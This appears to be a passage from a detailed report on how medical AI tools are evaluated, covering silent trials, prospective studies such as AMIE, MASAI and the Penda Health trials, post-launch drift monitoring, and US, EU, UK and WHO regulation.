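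The trials with clinicians mostly divide their results by the clinician's background. Spitzer and colleagues compared radiologists by experience, computer skills and specialty, but they used only 20 cases, too few to show whether radiologists catch a model's errors less often in some patients than in others. Breda and colleagues repeated their test on 1,509 people from a general US survey panel. The system's first five diagnoses included the correct one in 72.6% of cases, compared with 77.7% for Fitbit users. This suggests the results are not limited to people who own a fitness tracker, but it does not show whether accuracy differs between patient groups.

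### What a simulation leaves out

Simulations let researchers insert dangerous errors without harming anyone, but they change how people behave. In the mammogram study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A radiologist whose software is wrong once in 50 cases has less reason to stay alert, so automation bias might be worse in practice. But a radiologist responsible for a real patient may check more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment. Newer models make this harder to predict, because users get less practice spotting errors when a model makes fewer of them.

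Actors also have no reason to hide how much they drink, skip a test they can't afford or stop taking a drug that makes them feel sick. Liévin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended AMIE to care over several visits. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit were appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians' plans. However, the script determined each patient's condition at the next visit, so the AMIE study could not show whether the treatment would have worked.

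Simulations cannot measure whether AI tools for patients lead to fewer missed diagnoses or better health, and Handler notes that few studies of these tools track either outcome.

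## Evidence from working clinics

Hospitals can test a model on real patients in stages, giving it more influence over care at each stage. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends following tests on past cases with a silent trial, a small study with clinicians, and then a randomised trial. Surveillance continues for as long as the tool is in use. With this order, a model that works poorly on a hospital's data should fail before it can harm anyone.

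### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on live patient data without showing the output to the treating clinicians, then compares the output with what happened to the patients. This can reveal problems that tests on a cleaned set of past cases may miss, such as data that arrive late, incomplete or in a new format.

*The silent trial* describes a model meant to detect blocked kidneys in infants. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The developers found that the silent-trial data differed from the development data in the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format. After they corrected for these differences, the area was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data.

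Silent trials can also show whether accuracy changes over time. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent trial at a children's hospital in which a model predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months. The researchers calculated results for each month so they could detect a decline that a six-month average might hide.

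A silent trial cannot show whether staff would trust the model or whether patients would benefit. The methods used in silent trials also vary. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI, cites earlier work that found no formal guidance on running them.

More than half of US hospitals had the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses hospital records to predict sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), despite its weak performance. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite a 2021 external validation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the model's area under the curve as 0.63.

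If 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, a model with these results would flag 180 patients, including about 23 of the 70 with sepsis, so about 13% of its alerts would be correct. A hospital that ran the model for a few weeks without showing its alerts to staff would have seen that it flagged nearly one patient in five.

### AMIE with real patients

In the next stage, a few people use the tool under supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which had previously interviewed actors, at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with it by text up to five days before their urgent care appointments. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician due to see them received the transcript.

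A physician watched every chat and could stop it if someone was at risk of harm, the chat caused serious distress, the advice was potentially harmful, or the patient asked to stop. The team also paused recruitment after ten patients to check that the supervision was working.

The supervisors stopped no chats, but they added a clarification or correction in three. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Even so, two people revealed during the chat that they wanted help with one of these excluded problems, which the clinic had not recorded as the reason for their visit, and actors with fixed scripts would not have exposed this difficulty.

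Ninety-eight patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, doctors used the patients' records to establish a final diagnosis for each. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75% and in its top seven in 90%. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference standard was a clinician's judgement. The clinician may have read AMIE's suggestions first, which could have raised AMIE's score.

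Blinded physicians found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. Many of the clinicians had read AMIE's transcript, so the study did not compare AMIE with clinicians working alone. The clinicians could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not.

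The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improved care. It also cannot show whether AMIE works equally well for different groups, since only about 25 of the 98 patients were Black and eight were Hispanic. Participants had to speak English as their main language and use a computer rather than a phone.

### What a randomised trial adds

A randomised trial can show whether a tool changes care, because researchers assign the tool at random. They can randomise patients, clinicians or whole institutions. Randomising patients works poorly when the same doctor treats both groups, since the doctor may apply what they learned from the AI to patients in the control group.

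In a stepped rollout, every clinic eventually gets the tool, and researchers randomly assign when each one starts. This design suits a hospital group that cannot install the tool everywhere at once, but researchers have to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time, such as a winter rise in infections.

A trial's findings also depend on what the control group receives. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares a minimally prompted chatbot with AI tools designed to prepare patients for appointments. This design can show whether these tools are better than the chatbot, but not whether they are better than no AI.

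Researchers then have to choose which outcome to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that deaths matter most but depend on many things besides the tool, while outcomes that are easier to attribute to the tool matter less to patients.

### MASAI and breast screening

The strongest trial evidence is for a single-task tool for reading mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomised 105,934 Swedish women in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI's output determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

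| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from an earlier MASAI analysis that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. That analysis also found that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

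Interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI if it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI met the criterion because the upper limit was below 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the 12% reduction reported by Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) could be due to chance.

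The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so with AI it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later or would never have caused symptoms. Finding them sooner may save some women's lives, but it also leads to needless treatment of harmless cancers. MASAI measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, so it cannot show how many of the extra cancers were dangerous and how many were harmless.

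Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which is somewhat reassuring because in-situ cancers have not spread into nearby tissue and are more often harmless. The gain was consistent across ages and breast densities. In extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hard to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The trial had no data on race or ethnicity, and it tested one AI system in one country with moderately to highly experienced radiologists.

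### Penda Health and a language model

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tested a general-purpose language model in routine care. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule. The tool works from text, so the test did not measure how well a model reads images.

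*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The reviewers saw only the notes, so better record-keeping could explain some of the reduction. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

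A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It randomised 103 clinical officers, who train for three years and provide much of Kenya's primary care, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

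After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. One likely reason for the difference is that the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The busiest clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The adjusted result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

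The trial holds less information than its size suggests, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. A common approximation divides the number of patients by

1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × correlation between patients of the same clinician.

With about 91 patients per officer and a correlation of only 0.01 between patients of the same officer, the 9,347 patients analysed would provide about as much information as 4,900 independent patients.

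The tool did improve the records. Reviewers judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate more often in the AI group. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and the reviewers thought 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. At least 634 of those unjustified responses were to advice rated safe, even assuming that every neutral or unsafe piece of advice led to an unjustified response. Ignoring good advice therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than following bad advice.

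Penda had seen this in the earlier study, where it also ran the tool silently for clinicians in the control group. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left almost as many unresolved as those who could not. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the share left unresolved fell substantially. The later trial added no incentives, so its result reflects ordinary use and may understate what the tool could do with more support.

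Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalised, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe but acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, citing a calculation that detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients. They found no sign that the effect varied by age or sex, but only 136 patients were over 55.

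### How many cleared devices have trial evidence

Few medical AI products have evidence of this kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, and linked 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but three of the 34 linked to trials. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, three of them by race or ethnicity and none by language.

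The devices are mostly single-task tools. Abulibdeh and colleagues group them by medical specialty rather than by the range of tasks each performs, so their count does not show whether the FDA has cleared any generalist model.

They probably missed some trials. They looked for links in the FDA's device summaries, some of which they could not read in full, and did not search for unregistered studies. Their table lists no trials conducted entirely in one country other than the United States, so it seems to omit MASAI, even though MASAI was registered and the FDA has cleared the software it tested. The table also classes four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective.

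The earlier *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also reports few randomised trials, listing them for six of the 691 devices it covers, which were cleared up to 2023. Even if the newer analysis missed several trials for each one it found, most devices would still have none.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requiring post-clearance trials with at least 2,000 participants, patient-centred outcomes and planned subgroup analyses. The Kenyan trial suggests that 2,000 would often be too few, because it had more than 9,000 patients and still could not determine whether the tool changed an outcome that affected 2% of them.

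### Monitoring after launch

A tool that passes a trial can get worse later if the patients, the equipment or the way doctors work changes. Such a change in performance is called drift. The most direct way to detect it is to compare the model's results with later diagnoses, but patients the model classifies as healthy may never have another test. To find missed disease, a hospital needs specialists to recheck a random sample of those cases.

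A model can also appear to drift because it is working. If it warns that a patient is deteriorating and doctors stop the decline, the warning will count as a false alarm.

Drift in a small subgroup can take years to confirm. Suppose a model's false-negative rate doubles from 10% to 20%. By the formula used earlier for audits, confirming the change takes about 196 ill patients from before it and 196 from after. A hospital that sees 20 ill patients a month would need almost ten months of data from each period. For a subgroup that made up a tenth of those patients, it would need about eight years from each.

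Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling results. They can also watch for earlier signs, such as changes in the mix of patient ages, the image format or the share of patients the model flags in each subgroup. The kidney model's problems would have shown up in the age mix and the image format.

Incident reports can reveal serious errors that statistics miss. For example, Penda's staff reviewed any case in which a patient was harmed. But staff can report only what they notice, and automation bias makes a model's errors harder to notice. Someone also has to act on the reports. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) argues that it is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring and correcting clinical AI. It proposes a framework for assigning that responsibility, investigating incidents and informing patients.

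A stopping rule states in advance which results will lead a hospital to switch an AI tool off. AMIE's supervisors had such a rule for single conversations. MASAI's interim safety analysis had one for a whole programme. AI-supported screening had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women, and it found 6.1.

Rules based on repeated checks need to allow for false alarms. If a hospital tests for a decline every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. It could respond to a first warning by rechecking cases, and shut the system down immediately only for errors that could kill.

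Research offers little guidance on which monitoring methods work. Of the 39 sources reviewed in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline.

There is also little evidence about what hospitals do. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. The article does not name the review, so readers cannot check how it chose the studies or defined oversight. The headline overstates the finding, since a hospital may oversee a tool without describing this in a paper. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* supports a more cautious claim, as it found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their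 models.

### When the model changes before the trial ends

Developers often replace a model faster than researchers can test it. MASAI finished recruiting in December 2022, and its final results appeared in January 2026. By then, a newer version of Transpara, the software used in the trial, had been available to clinics for about a year. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released several newer models before the results appeared.

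After 50 conversations during the study, the team switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. Each model was therefore tested in about 50 conversations. Neither had a safety stop, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% for either one.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The software scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily (963 of 3,071, up from 774).

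After the update, the number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, from 90 to 89 out of 200. But 23 cancers had moved up to the top score and 24 had dropped below it, so the result changed for nearly a quarter of these women. A hospital that compared only the totals would have missed this. The test used past mammograms, so it does not show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

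Repeating a trial of 100,000 women after every update would be impractical. Some findings should outlast a particular version, such as the tendency of Penda's clinicians to ignore warnings until they had coaching. Others, such as the false-negative rate, belong to the version tested. A hospital could match its retests to what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, same use | Run both versions on stored local cases, review the cases where they disagree, compare subgroups, recheck the threshold, then run the new version silently |
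| New scanner or record system | Silent trial with the new data |
| New way of presenting results to staff | Test of whether staff catch known errors |
| New task or group of patients | The whole sequence, including a trial if errors could cause serious harm |

For a generalist model, the stored cases need to cover every task the hospital uses it for, because an update can improve performance on one task and worsen it on another. MedGemma 1.5, for example, did worse than the previous version on one set of radiology questions. The hospital also needs the supplier to announce each update and keep the old version available until the comparison is finished.

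## What regulators and hospitals require before use

The law requires few of the tests described so far. How much evidence a regulator asks for depends largely on what the maker says the tool is for. A hospital that wants more evidence usually has to demand it from the supplier or gather it itself.

### When software counts as a medical device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) notes that the FDA does not usually regulate AI for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing. The same model could therefore be regulated as part of a device when it is used to detect hip fractures, but not when it is used to schedule the surgery.

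Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

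The first condition excludes any multimodal model that reads medical images. A picture taken for a non-medical purpose, such as a holiday photograph, counts as a medical image if a product examines a mole in it.

Software that reads only text faces fewer restrictions. It may summarise a radiologist's written findings and recommend a diagnosis, provided that a clinician reviews and finalises the text and the software meets the other conditions. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who says the FDA would have regulated this under its 2022 guidance. A model that reads X-rays is a device, but one that summarises the radiologist's notes may not be, even though the surgeon would see the same error if either model reported a left hip fracture as being on the right.

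The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), points out that the guidance does not address AI directly, so it is unclear how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the fourth condition. In the stress tests described earlier, some models justified correct answers with features that were not in the image. A doctor reading such an explanation would not be checking the real basis for the answer.

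### How a chatbot can fall outside the rules

Because the definition of a medical device depends on intended use, a company can offer a chatbot for general information, tell users not to use it for diagnosis, and stay outside device law even if many of them upload scans. The FDA can look past a disclaimer to how the company markets the product. But the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine, so device law does little to stop a doctor from consulting a general-purpose chatbot about a patient.

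Companies that openly offer to interpret images have less room to avoid FDA oversight. The American College of Radiology reads the guidance as confirming that the FDA generally regulates online services that interpret medical images for consumers. The rules on written advice to patients are less clear. The exemption does not cover such advice, but Covington notes that the FDA announced no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers. The Oxford trial found a wide gap in this kind of use between the models' knowledge and the decisions people made.

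### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. The process can require very little clinical evidence, as it did for UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The maker compared the app with an earlier insulin system, documented its software testing, and supplied human-factors studies, which test whether people can use a product safely. The summary gives no results by age, sex, race or language. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows that the agency cleared the app on December 23, 2025, 85 days after receiving the application.

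UpDoc's maker promotes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The language model handles the conversation, while fixed rules calculate the dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor. This removes much of the danger because the model cannot invent a dose. But if a patient reported a blood sugar of "one fifteen" and the app recorded 150, the rules would calculate a dose from the wrong number. The FDA's summary does not mention a language model or give an error rate for spoken readings.

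Similarity is a reasonable test when a new device differs only slightly from a well-studied one. It is harder to apply to a generalist model, since no earlier device does all the same tasks.

The FDA's main recommendations for AI devices are in a draft from January 2025. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the draft covers validation, reducing bias, and labels that explain a device's limits. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds that the draft encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations. An FDA agenda lists this guidance, and another on human-factors information, among those the agency still has to finalise, though neither the draft nor the final version would be binding on device makers.

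The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on January 7, according to Sheppard Mullin's *Deregulation on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance that the FDA reissued three weeks later still cites a document with the same title and links to the international group of regulators that developed it.

### Updates agreed in advance

A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a maker expects to make to a device and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Knobbe Martens describes August 2025 guidance on such plans for AI devices.

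UpDoc's plan covers six categories of change, including new insulin products, a different maximum dose and additional languages. Each change must pass every automated test, and the dosing rules must keep giving the same dose for the same inputs. This works for fixed rules because testers can state the correct output in advance. A model that writes X-ray reports has no single correct output, so its plan would have to specify how many more missed findings, and in which patients, would block an update. A check of average performance could miss a decline on a single task, like the one in MedGemma 1.5.

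A plan also helps less if the product runs on another company's model, because that company may change the model without asking the device maker.

### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

FDA advisers discussed generative AI in November 2024. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the advisers disagreed about whether manufacturers or health systems should be accountable for these products, and some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all.

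In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The paper gives the clearest indication so far of what the agency might ask for, but it sets no requirements and is not even draft guidance.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices rates risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, although both are only advice. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

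Makers would test the finished product, not just the model inside it, on up to ten abilities. These include recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, giving consistent answers on repeated runs, and performing well across patient groups. Refusing too many questions or sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure.

The next stage would check the product under more realistic conditions, through tests on past patients, silent trials, consultations with actors, clinicians' assessment of real cases, or prospective studies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. The agency asks whether it should sometimes assess clinicians and AI as a team. The GPT-4 trials described earlier support doing so, because the model's lead over physicians did not predict how much it would help them.

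Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert, objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the paper does not explain how makers should define the design requirements from which pass marks would follow. Without defensible pass marks, a maker could run all ten kinds of test and still not know whether its product was good enough.

### Europe, the UK and the World Health Organization

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent assessor, called a notified body, before sale. Makers must evaluate clinical evidence, reduce the risk of user error, and monitor the product after launch. The regulation does not require a randomised trial for every device, and it has no general list of patient groups for which makers must report results.

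The EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices that need a notified body's approval as high-risk. Their makers must use sufficiently representative data, examine it for bias and design the devices for human oversight. The instructions must also state how well the device performs for specific groups, where appropriate.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on July 27, 2026. The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Most AI medical devices belong to the second group. Lawmakers delayed the deadlines so that companies would have the technical standards before they had to comply.

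The amendment also lets the European Commission limit AI Act duties where sector-specific laws already impose similar AI requirements, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains. For medical devices, the effect will depend on what the Commission accepts as similar. A general duty to evaluate clinical evidence, for example, is weaker than a specific duty to look for bias.

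In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) likewise regulates software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. Its AI Airlock programme, launched in 2024, lets developers work with the regulator on evidence problems, but taking part does not count as approval.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models in January 2024. It recommends independent audits after large-scale release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. The guidance calls for subgroup results more directly than the device laws do, but it has no legal force.

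| Rules | Subgroup results | External validation | Human-factors testing | Outcome evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device clearance | Recommended in draft | Recommended in draft | Recommended, depending on risk | Not generally required |
| EU and UK device law | No general requirement | No general requirement | Makers must reduce user error | Clinical evidence required, but not always a trial |
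| EU AI Act, mostly from 2028 for devices | Required where appropriate | Not specified | Human oversight required | Not specified |
| WHO guidance | Recommended after release | Independent audits recommended | No set test | Impact audits recommended |

### What the reporting standards ask for

Researchers have written separate standards for publishing studies of medical AI. Under TRIPOD-LLM, studies of language models should report details such as the model version, the prompts and how people judged the output. Under DECIDE-AI, small, early studies in live clinics should report how clinicians used the tool and what went wrong. Under CONSORT-AI, randomised trials should report how the researchers handled unusable inputs, such as a blurred scan, and how they analysed errors. STANDING Together covers datasets, and developers who follow it should document who is in the data and who is missing.

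These standards cover how studies are reported, not whether a tool may be used. A trial could follow CONSORT-AI perfectly and report that the tool harmed patients, and a product such as UpDoc can enter the market without a clinical study. Hospitals can still use the standards as a list of questions for suppliers. For example, if a published study does not name the model version, the hospital cannot tell whether the results apply to the product being sold.

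### Checks inside hospitals

A federal rule issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars US health providers that receive federal funds, including hospitals, from discriminating through decision-support tools. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule does not prescribe a test or a sample size.

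The focus on inputs suits risk calculators better than image models. An X-ray model may have no field for race, yet researchers could partly recover patients' race from CheXzero's representations of their X-rays. The general ban on discrimination also covers such a model, but a hospital that searched only for a race field would miss it.

Peter Elkin of the University at Buffalo told the FDA's advisers that local governance probably matters more than national, "because value sets are often local", according to RAPS. For example, one hospital may accept more false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, while another may have no specialists free to follow them up. In a well-resourced hospital, a committee of clinicians, data specialists and safety staff typically reviews the intended use, tests the tool on the hospital's past patients and may run a silent trial. It then decides who will monitor the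 tool and who can switch it off.

In a 2025 national survey in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues found that most US hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, but fewer than half had checked them for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances and those in larger systems were more likely to run local checks.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model well. Suppose 1% of chest X-rays show a collapsed lung. A hospital that takes 20,000 X-rays a year can test a model on 200 collapsed lungs, and if the model finds them all, its true miss rate is probably below 1.5%. A rural hospital that takes 2,000 a year has only 20 such cases, so even if the model finds them all, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%. Pooling cases with similar hospitals would help, but more money would not solve the problem.

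Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is asking whether independent organisations could hold secret test sets and carry out some of the testing. That would spare small hospitals much of the work, but they would still need to check whether the tool works with their own scanners and staff.

### The dispute over how much proof to demand

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The disagreement began before the paper was published. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways.

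Abulibdeh and colleagues, who proposed the mandatory trials described earlier, are concerned about untested harm and about errors that may affect some patients more than others. The trials and audits in earlier sections support both concerns. The proposal by Abulibdeh and colleagues would not require proof of every device's benefit before release, because the trials would take place after clearance.

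Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, wants to move much of the burden of evaluation from before release to after it. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The first point is sound, since developers replaced several of the models in this report before their trials finished. But monitoring finds a failure only after the tool has reached patients, and a company has less reason to look hard for problems in a product it is already selling.

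The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It says the FDA could err in either direction. Delay is harmful if a tool works, and a simple calculation shows when that harm outweighs the risk of early release.

Suppose a tool has a 70% chance of being beneficial, in which case it prevents 100 serious errors a year. Otherwise it causes 300 a year. A study that would settle the matter takes two years. Releasing the tool now would prevent an expected 140 errors in that time (0.7 × 100 × 2). If nobody noticed the harm, early release would also cause an expected 180 (0.3 × 300 × 2), so it would be better to wait. If monitoring exposed a harmful tool and the hospital stopped using it within three months, the expected harm would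 fall to about 23 errors, and early release would be better. In general, early release does more good than waiting if

*p* × *b* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *h* × *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the tool is beneficial, *b* and *h* are the yearly benefit and harm, *T* is the length of the study, and *D* is how long a harmful tool stays in use during that time.

The case for early release therefore depends heavily on how quickly monitoring can detect problems, which takes longest for small groups. As in the earlier example of drift, a hospital might confirm a decline within months for its patients as a whole but need years for a small subgroup. Early release could therefore be worth the risk for most patients but not for a minority, unless hospitals pool their data or the maker tests that group before launch.

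Supporters of early release also point to the faults of existing care. The Seoul study showed that radiologists miss significant findings too, so it would be unreasonable to demand a perfect model. The FDA is asking whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise get, including delayed review by a specialist or no care at all. That comparison is fair for a clinic that has no radiologist. But a tool that improves care there could still be worse than a radiologist, so evidence from that clinic would not justify using the tool to replace radiologists elsewhere.

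Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after release to resolve some doubts about a device's effectiveness, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept less evidence before release in exchange for such data. She also thinks some of the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers. If the FDA accepted weaker evidence before it could enforce the monitoring, patients would face more risk without the safeguard meant to justify it.
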